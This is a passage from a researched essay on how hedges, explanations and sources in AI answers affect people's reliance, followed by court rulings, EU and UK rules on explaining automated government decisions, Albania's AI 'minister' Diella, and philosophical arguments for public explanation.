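| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases means little. But a developer who replaced "pretty sure" with "pretty confident" could probably get people to rely on the model more without making it more accurate. Yeh and colleagues add that different readers take the same phrase to mean different probabilities.

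In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges in AI answers affect people who are free to check those answers. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For one group, half the AI's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but". This group agreed with the AI less often (74.8% against 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%) than a group that saw no hedges. The wording "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

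The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges can't have helped people by showing which answers were likely to be wrong. The group did about as well on unhedged answers as on hedged ones, which suggests that the hedges made people more careful in general. More caution helps when half the answers are wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers. People who had no AI, most of whom searched the internet, got 74.2% right, so the hedges roughly restored the accuracy people would have had without the AI.

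### What candour costs the adviser

The people who saw "I'm not sure, but" were also less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges). A company that wants returning users therefore has a reason to remove hedges, even if the hedges make those users more accurate.

Research on human communicators suggests that stating uncertainty need not reduce trust much. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which people read facts such as unemployment figures with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague statement that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more. An AI that says "between 60% and 70%" might likewise lose less trust than one that says "I'm not sure",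 though readers could treat a chatbot differently from a statistics office.

Overconfidence damages credibility once people discover it. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses who differed in confidence. The confident witnesses were more credible at first. When a witness turned out to be wrong about something, those who had been sure of it lost more credibility than those who had expressed doubt, and could end up the less credible of the two. People apparently cared whether a witness's confidence matched what the witness knew.

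But Tenney's participants learned about the error. The people in both of Kim and colleagues' experiments weren't told whether the AI had been right, and ordinary users often aren't either. Someone who asks a chatbot for a historical date and never looks it up has no chance to learn that its confidence was misplaced. People can punish a badly calibrated adviser only if somebody shows them the outcomes, which is another argument for the scored public records discussed earlier.

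### Explanations persuade for right and wrong answers alike

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations in tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no improvement over showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

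Those were specialised systems, and one might hope that the fuller explanations a chatbot writes would be easier to judge. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose answers came from ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right on half the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither. These are the shares of its right and wrong answers that people accepted:

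| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The differences are negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. The relevant result is that explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7, averaged over answers with and without sources. So people became more trusting but not noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

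Their ratings of the explanations fit this. On a seven-point scale of how good the justification was, explanations without sources averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from roughly two thirds without an explanation or sources to 28% with an explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 430 million for the continent and 213 million for Brazil, which is about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, but it suggests that a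 written explanation can help readers who check it for contradictions.

Longer explanations also make AI answers more persuasive without helping people judge whether they are right. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, with a median of about 60 to 115 words, with responses of about nine words that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers with long explanations but no better at identifying the wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the short responses). Readers probably take length as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable with people, who usually run out of things to say about a subject they know nothing about, but a language model can write at length whether or not it knows the subject.

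Evidence can also leave people confident in their own mistaken judgements. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested small groups of people who checked claims with retrieved passages, AI explanations, both or neither. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average confidence of those who had help stayed above 0.6 even when they judged a claim wrongly. People without help were mostly guessing and, appropriately, were never very confident.

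Questioning a chatbot about its explanations seldom led people to correct a mistake in a small study that Kim and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT on factual and mathematical questions. In a second round, participants pressed it further, for instance by asking it for sources or telling it that it was wrong. Of the 47 answers participants gave after this, 44 were the same as before. Their confidence had risen in 19 cases and fallen in 8. Some of the extra confidence was deserved, because most of the answers were right to begin with.

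None of these experiments had a doctor or an official give the same explanations, so they don't show that people are more gullible with AI than with human experts. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so by the formula above, explanations that make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, will improve their average score more often. But those explanations still won't help people find the remaining mistakes.

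### How many people open the sources

In the 2025 experiment, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which explanations failed to do. On average, the links raised acceptance of right answers by about 4 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 8. They were real and mostly accurate, which readers can't always count on. The improvement also wasn't large in absolute terms. With sources and no explanation, the best of the four formats, people got 52.6% of these difficult questions right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

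Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time. When the AI was wrong, people who had opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who hadn't. This may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources. Even people who had opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Tasks took about two minutes when people opened a source and about one minute when they didn't.

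People also seem to overstate how much they check. In the 2024 experiment on hedges, software recorded participants opening a link for about 31 to 35% of the answers, but participants reported basing their own answer partly on reading the linked sources for 64 to 72%. Some may have meant that they had read the list of links. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer". Surveys that ask users whether they check sources will therefore probably overestimate how often they do.

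The participants were crowdworkers earning a few dollars for a task with nothing at stake, and someone deciding on an operation may read more carefully. Still, an adviser's list of sources can't protect readers who treat the list itself as proof. Kim and colleagues found that participants often did this, and that some rejected answers just because they had no links.

### Attitudes to AI in public office

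Whether people would accept an AI as an official is a different question, and most of the evidence on it is opinion about systems the respondents have never used. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12% on survey experiments, and 21 of the studies dealt with public administration. People tended to be more favourable when they saw AI as helping human judgement than when they saw it as replacing that judgement or threatening their rights. People can also trust an AI because they trust the institution that uses it, as a patient who trusts a hospital may trust its diagnostic system.

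Two European experiments illustrate both findings. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), researchers in Germany, asked 572 people to evaluate decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. People tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. They rated joint decisions about as highly as those by politicians alone for process and results, but considered politicians alone more open to citizens' input. In Belgium, Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues (2023) told some people about the ethical safeguards in a government AI project. This did little to change their trust in the project, and their existing attitudes, such as trust in government, mattered more. If that holds elsewhere, governments may not gain trust by publishing good safeguards.

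People might trust AI more when they distrust other people. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, the paper that proposed "deferred trust", asked 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students whom they would turn to in 30 situations. They chose an adult 35% of the time, an AI chatbot 28%, and peers, priests or voice assistants the rest of the time. In nine situations, typically factual ones such as finding out what year the light bulb was invented, they chose the chatbot 74% of the time. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less appeared more likely to choose AI.

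This is weak evidence for the theory. The link comes mainly from models that predicted who would choose AI in three of the situations, and their AUROCs were only 0.54 to 0.63, not much better than chance. The predictions were correct 61 to 71% of the time, but most students chose AI in such situations, so always predicting "AI" would probably have been at least as accurate. The students were also choosing a guide, which is very different from accepting a binding decision. Someone who asks a chatbot to look up a date may well object to one that sets her benefits.

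### Accepting a decision that goes against you

Governments need people to comply with decisions they dislike. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to comply "losers' consent". It depends partly on felt legitimacy, people's belief that the process was fair. But a process deserves trust only if it is honest, competent and reliable, whatever people believe about it.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studied how legitimate people felt a decision was, in a randomised experiment with 181 Americans. Participants voted on three proposals about work, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Some had first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some could explore a map of the interviewed participants, arranged by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal, and listen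 to recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. The AI did not make the decision, which participants saw as the result of a majority vote.

People who explored the map trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better, by 0.77. They were somewhat more willing to abide by it (0.34), though this result was less certain. Their support for the policies did not detectably change, but hearing from the other side seems to have made losing more acceptable to them.

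Trust rose much less among those who had given an interview, by about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took the result harder. One interviewed participant, who had not seen the map, said that when a result went their way, "they must have listened", but that they wouldn't feel heard if it didn't.

The results were simulated. The researchers chose which profiles each person saw so that everybody lost. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. This was a sensible way to study people on the losing side, and the recorded experiences were genuine. But the map increased trust in results that no vote had produced, among people on both sides of the question. A government with bad intentions could use the same display to win acceptance for whatever it had already decided.

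Some participants suspected that the vote percentages weren't real. One was reassured, according to the researchers, by hearing their own recording, which convinced them that the profiles belonged to real participants. They were right about the profiles, but the recording wasn't evidence that anyone had counted the votes honestly.

As with the two acceptance rates at the start of this section, researchers could show the same map to people affected by an honestly counted vote and to people affected by a rigged one, then compare how many in each group accept the result. If the map raises acceptance equally in both groups, it has made people feel better about the process without helping them judge it. They could judge it better if they also had evidence that differs between the two cases, such as an independent count or a way to look up how the system recorded their own vote.

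## What have courts and governments required of automated decisions?

Between 2016 and 2025, courts in Wisconsin, Texas, The Hague and Luxembourg ruled on how much a government or company must reveal about software that affects people's sentences, jobs, benefits or credit. They considered whether the person affected, or a court acting for that person, could check what the software had done, and none of them ordered anyone to publish a formula. They disagreed about how much checking is enough.

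### A prison sentence and a secret score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that compares an offender with groups of past offenders and rates the risk of another crime from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

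Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis could see 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including his 12 previous arrests, but not how COMPAS turned them into scores. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, as Loomis thought, or only compared men with other men, as the state said.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could verify the answers and argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. That protects a defendant against errors in the data but not errors in the formula. If the police had arrested Loomis ten times, he could have corrected the recorded 12, but he couldn't have found out whether that would lower his score from 8 to 6 or leave it at 8.

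The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. And any report containing COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the weighting of factors secret
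- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population
- its makers did not design it for sentencing

These warnings are accurate. A judge who reads them learns that a defendant's score of 8 may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so she still doesn't know how to use it.

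The court thought the score had done Loomis no harm, mainly because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But at sentencing the judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons, and people's later accounts of what influenced them are unreliable, as the experiments on judges and shoppers showed.

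Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply. There is little point in showing a judge a score that can never change the sentence. But if the score sometimes decides a close case, that defendant goes to prison because of a number nobody in the courtroom can explain. The distinction makes more sense for the conditions of supervision, such as drug testing, where the court allowed judges more freedom to use the scores.

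Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. She also cited a 2014 study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that finding holds up, Wisconsin could have used a short formula that was just as accurate and not a trade secret.

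The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Loomis's sentence stood, and Wisconsin's courts could keep using COMPAS with the warnings attached.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

A year after *Loomis*, a federal court in Texas took a stricter view. From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a system called EVAAS, which divided each teacher's estimated effect on results by the estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the lowest of five ratings.

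In 2012 the Houston Independent School District made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of having at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective leave. The share who left rose from about 20% in 2011–12 to 25% in 2013–14, well short of the goal. The district maintained that it had not dismissed anyone for low scores alone, but the court in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) found that the records indicated otherwise.

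Luck alone would have given some competent teachers the lowest rating. If the index behaved like an ordinary test statistic, about 23 of every 1,000 teachers whose pupils really improved at the average rate would have scored below −2 in any one year. A teacher had good reason to want to know whether she was one of them, or whether someone had entered her pupils' results wrongly.

SAS kept the code that produced the teachers' scores secret from both the teachers and the district, which neither audited the scores nor paid anyone else to do so. The district conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The union's expert also failed to reproduce the scores, although he had seen far more of the code than any teacher could. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because a correction required paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might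 change other teachers' scores.

The court applied an existing rule that a public school must tell a teacher why it is dismissing her, in enough detail for her to show any error. The teachers had ample evidence that Houston had not given them enough detail to check how their scores were calculated, so the court refused to dismiss that claim. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching.

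The court also let SAS keep its algorithm secret. It said that when a public agency uses a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy. This seems fair to both sides, since a company can protect its formula, but a government that wants to dismiss people based on their scores has to buy a scoring system that those people can check.

The district settled the case before trial in October 2017, agreeing not to end teachers' contracts on the basis of value-added scores as long as those scores remained unverifiable. According to the AFT, the Houston teachers' national union, the district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and to set up a panel that included teachers to discuss appraisals. It had ended its contract with SAS the year before.

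The facts explain much of the difference from *Loomis*. Loomis had the answers that went into his score, and his judge gave other reasons for the sentence. In Houston, the score itself was the ground for dismissal. It also depended on the results of pupils across the state, so a teacher could not have told whether her score was right even by checking every figure about her own class.

### A fraud detector that nobody could inspect

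In the Netherlands, a legal challenge targeted the law behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). The system combined records from different government agencies and used a risk model to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Inspectors could then investigate them. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that social affairs officials devised SyRI in 2014 and that four local authorities used it.

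The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people who knew them could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The law also did not require the state to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so they might never know there was a result to challenge.

In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled for a coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But any intrusion into private life has to strike a fair balance, and the court found that the legislation failed to do so because it was too opaque and too hard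 to verify.

The state described SyRI's model as fairly simple and said that it did not learn from data, but the judges could not assess this because the state had not shown them the model. They also could not tell whether SyRI treated people unfairly because of their background. This was a concern, since local authorities had aimed the system at poorer neighbourhoods. The American Society of International Law recounts that Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had warned the court about the threat to poor people's rights.

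The state's argument for secrecy has some merit. If inspectors take low water use as a sign that nobody lives at an address, a fraudster who knows this can leave a tap running. That is a reason to withhold the indicator from the public, but not from a judge or an independent auditor. The SyRI law did not provide for such an independent check on each project, and the court was not satisfied by a promise that someone inside the government had looked at the model.

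The ruling deprived the SyRI provisions of legal force, and the government did not appeal. However, the ruling did not end the linking of government databases. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on sharing data between public bodies and private partners.

### Ten euros a month

The fullest answer to what an explanation should contain comes from a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a contract of about €10 a month to a customer, known in the case as CK, because the data company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor in an automated assessment. She asked how the data company had reached that result.

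CK's right to ask came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied a score, and the operator had decided to refuse CK. But in December 2023 the EU Court of Justice had held in a German case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. A supplier of such scores therefore can't avoid explaining them just by calling them advice.

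An Austrian court had already ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. She had to go back to court to get the missing information, and the judges in Vienna asked the EU court exactly what the company had to tell her. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Mondaq's summary, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how.

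Because of the word "actually", a company can't satisfy the law with a plausible justification written afterwards. CK was entitled to a true explanation, in the sense used in the earlier sections.

The court also said that sending her the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. It suggested the company might tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the company could say she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This is close to Vaassen's idea that a cause is something which, if changed, would change the outcome.

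An explanation like this is short and useful, but a company can choose which change to report. Suppose CK would have passed with two more years at her address, or with the same history in a richer district. If the company would rather not discuss districts, it can truthfully mention only the years, just as an adviser can cite three favourable studies out of ten. So CK also needs someone who can see the whole calculation.

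Austrian law had said that people generally have no right of access where it would endanger a company's secrets, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site. Dun & Bradstreet relied on this rule to withhold its calculation and its exact data sources. The EU court held that a country may not settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance with a general rule. A company that claims information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

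A judge can examine the formula without revealing it to the company's competitors or to fraudsters, which solves a problem that the Wisconsin and Hague courts could not. This works only if the judge understands the formula, though she can appoint an expert, as the court in Vienna did. Few people will go to the EU's highest court over €10 a month, so CK's case will help others mainly if companies now write better explanations without being sued.

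### The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR leaves a gap, because its rules on automated decisions cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement. A caseworker who signs off on what the software recommends can take a decision outside them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, partly fills the gap:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those made solely by automated means | Those based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person takes them |
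| Who must explain | Whoever controls the personal data | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system |
| What they must explain | The logic involved | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly serious way, and she must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include many decisions about jobs, education, public benefits and credit. According to Agent Liability EU's unofficial guide, *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The Act also allows other laws to make exceptions.

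If Houston were in the EU, a dismissed teacher could use Article 86 to ask the school district what part her score had played in the decision, but not to demand the score's formula from SAS. The district would have to explain a system it did not understand, using whatever instructions SAS had supplied. If she asked for "the main elements of the decision", the district might tell her only that her pupils' progress was well below average.

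It is hard to say whether the right applies yet. The AI Act was to apply in general from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended it that year through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which Article 86 covers. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved.

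Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have begun on 2 August 2026. However, the article that defines which systems are high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, now applies to these systems only from 2 December 2027, as does the duty on suppliers to give deployers proper instructions. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 would have nothing to apply to. This is probably the better reading, but a claimant could reasonably argue the opposite, and no court is known to have decided the point. Anyone who needs an explanation before December 2027 would be safer asking under the GDPR, if it covers their case.

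Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already in use before the deadline generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. The original Act required such systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed. A welfare office that keeps its present software unchanged could therefore go years without having to explain its decisions to claimants under Article 86.

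### The UK's register of government algorithms

All these rights depend on the person knowing that software was involved. A public register can help people find out. In November 2021, the UK became one of the first countries to set a national standard for such a register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies fill in a template for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly. The first part is a short summary in plain language. The second covers who is responsible for the tool, how staff use its output, what data it uses and what risks the body has identified.

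Few bodies used the standard while it was voluntary. In February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments, though no Act of Parliament requires it. In November, the Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the announcement. The register then held nine records, while an independent count had found at least 55 automated tools in public use. The register therefore covered at most about one in six of the tools counted, though the count included bodies outside central government that had no obligation to register.

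The government later published more records, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 by January 2025. Departments have added others since. It is still hard to tell how complete the register is, because nobody has published a full list of the tools in use. Departments may also leave out tools or details for reasons such as national security or preventing fraud.

Those exemptions can keep the most important cases off the register. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal assessment of software that the Department for Work and Pensions used to check claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The assessment found that the software selected people for investigation at different rates depending on age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned this from a freedom of information request by the Public Law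 Project, a legal charity, and not from the register. The department did not disclose which groups the software selected more often, arguing that fraudsters could use the information. The Dutch government made the same argument about SyRI.

The department pointed out that a member of staff always makes the final decision. That is some protection, but a person the software wrongly selects may still wait longer for money she needs for food, even if the staff member decides correctly.

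Even a complete register would not have helped the Houston teachers much, because they already knew that EVAAS existed and roughly what it measured. A record describes a system in general, so a claimant can learn from it that software checks her claim and whom to ask about it, but not why the software picked her.

### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Albania promised much more than any of these governments. Diella began in 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it minister of state for artificial intelligence and said that it would take over public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. The European Commission has repeatedly complained about corruption in public contracts in its reports on Albania, which wants to join the EU.

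Diella, Albania's AI minister, appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. In a pre-recorded video, the avatar told parliament that it had no personal ambitions or interests and promised decisions without prejudice, favouritism or nepotism, according to *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE in ABC Color. The following month, at a conference in Berlin, it spoke of government by "data, algorithms, and transparent dashboards". Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) adds that Prime Minister Rama joked there that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father". A company bidding against Rama's friends would not want Diella to be loyal to him.

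A year later, Diella does not seem to have decided any tenders. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded in September 2026 that Diella's role in procurement was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's procurement agency, told the network that the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told EFE that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

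The government gave Diella a ministerial title about a year before anyone had finished specifying what the system should do. When Rama announced the appointment, Reuters noted that the government had given no details of human oversight and had not addressed the risk of someone manipulating the system. Reporting since then has not turned up any published account of the data Diella would use to judge bids, its code or instructions, or the people who could change them. EFE also reports that the government never named anyone who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

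The public knows that AKSHI, the government's information technology agency, built and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A bidder can infer something from this about the quality of the underlying model, but nothing about how it would score her bid. If the criteria favour one supplier, even an incorruptible program will favour that supplier every time.

Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime allege that people in charge of the agency AKSHI took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. They have charged the agency's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, who was placed under house arrest, and two businessmen linked to technology companies that dealt with AKSHI. The authorities have also frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

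These are allegations, and the reports mention no convictions. According to EFE, there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. But if the allegations are true, people who fixed tenders controlled the system that was supposed to stop tender-fixing, and the public could not check what they had built.

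Anila Bisha, the actor who lent the chatbot Diella her image and voice, sued the government in early 2026. She says she agreed to play a digital assistant on e-Albania and that nobody asked her about playing a minister. The government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless.

The opposition Democratic Party took the question of responsibility to the Constitutional Court. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected a request by 39 members of parliament to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees concerning Diella. It published its reasoning a month later. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges as calling Diella a computer program without legal personality, which has no rights of its own and cannot act independently. The rules on who may become a minister therefore do not apply to it. The decrees had legal effect only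 for the prime minister and created no new powers, so the court held that it could not review them in the abstract. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

The court described Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement, which is hard to reconcile with Kashta's statement a few weeks earlier that the project was still in development. Legally, though, the ruling diminishes Diella's role, because a minister who cannot act independently can't award a contract, so any decision made with Diella's help must belong to a human official. Kristaqi had argued that a named person should answer in law for Diella's decisions, but the reports of the ruling do not say that the court named one.

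Diella kept the title of minister. In November 2026 it presented a new centralised system for public purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci - Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri* (2026). The reform aims to increase transparency, but a company that loses a tender under it will need to know which official made the decision and on what grounds, and a video from the avatar can't substitute for that information.

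## What would have to be open in a system that governs?

Most people would choose a drug that works better for reasons nobody knows over one that doctors understand. Some defenders of opaque software conclude that a government should likewise use whichever system decides most accurately, whether or not anyone can explain it.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) replies that medicine has advantages that government software often lacks. Researchers can test the drug in randomised trials. In a decent health system, patients also have good reason to trust their doctors, who want the same result as they do. But when a judge detains a defendant because software predicts rearrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. And a welfare department saves money when it refuses a claim, so its interests may conflict with the claimant's.

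The patient can also turn down both drugs. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) point out that people usually choose to deal with a lender or an employer, but that their dealings with welfare or child protection offices are largely or wholly involuntary. They argue that legitimate decision-making requires both a rational basis for trust and a "meaningful ability to exercise distrust". A patient can exercise distrust by ignoring the advice, but a welfare claimant can't, so openness is useful to the claimant only if it gives her, or someone acting for her, another way to act on her distrust.

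### Publicity in Kant and Rawls

The idea that rulers owe the public openness long predates AI. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if publicly announcing the principle behind it would defeat the action's purpose. A welfare office that refuses valid claims because few people appeal would fail this test, since announcing the policy would lead many more people to appeal. A tax office that keeps its fraud indicators secret could pass, because it can announce that policy without revealing the indicators. Kant warned that passing the test does not prove that a principle is just, since a ruler with overwhelming power could announce an unjust principle and still act on it.

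John Rawls wanted the citizens of a just society to know the principles that govern their institutions, and to know that other citizens accept them too. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he added that on fundamental questions, citizens should justify political power with reasons that others could reasonably accept. Lazar notes that this requires the state's coercive acts to be justifiable, which is different from requiring the state to explain how it reached its decisions.

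Almost everyone could accept the principle behind Australia's Robodebt scheme, that people should repay benefits they weren't entitled to. But its software calculated debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income, and send her a bill. In 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Applying Kant's or Rawls's test to the scheme's stated principle alone would not have exposed the error.

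### Who is owed an explanation

Lazar therefore argues for a duty to explain how the powerful actually decide. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Power over other people threatens their freedom, their equality with the powerful and their control over the society they share. Good results are not enough to answer this worry. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have authority from the people they govern.
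2. Proper procedures include some way to hold officials to account when they break the rules.
3. Nobody can hold officials to account for breaches that nobody can detect.
4. So a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are following the procedures and have the authority they claim. This requires an explanation of how they decide.

Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. He may be one of the 100, but you can't tell him from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority over you.

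Step 3 is hard to dispute. Lazar also makes a stronger and more doubtful claim, that a government whose legitimacy nobody can check is illegitimate almost by definition. An honest inspector with secret access could detect and punish breaches. But citizens couldn't tell whether she was doing her job, so they would have the same problem with her as with the stranger.

On Lazar's account, the government owes its explanation mainly to the political community. The explanation can usually cover the system as a whole and needn't describe the model's inner workings. He also thinks a person often has no complaint of her own if the decision about her was right on its merits, however the government reached it. A government could therefore satisfy much of his argument by explaining its software to parliament and sending a claimant a one-line refusal, which gives her surprisingly little.

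Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that institutions people can't realistically leave are fair and legitimate only if people can speak up for themselves within them. They need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them and get mistakes corrected. To do this, they need to know the rules, the main reasons for them and what generally helps someone meet them, but usually not what went on in the official's mind. When campaigners publicised Robodebt's averaging method, people could correct mistaken debts without learning how the software had processed their own files.

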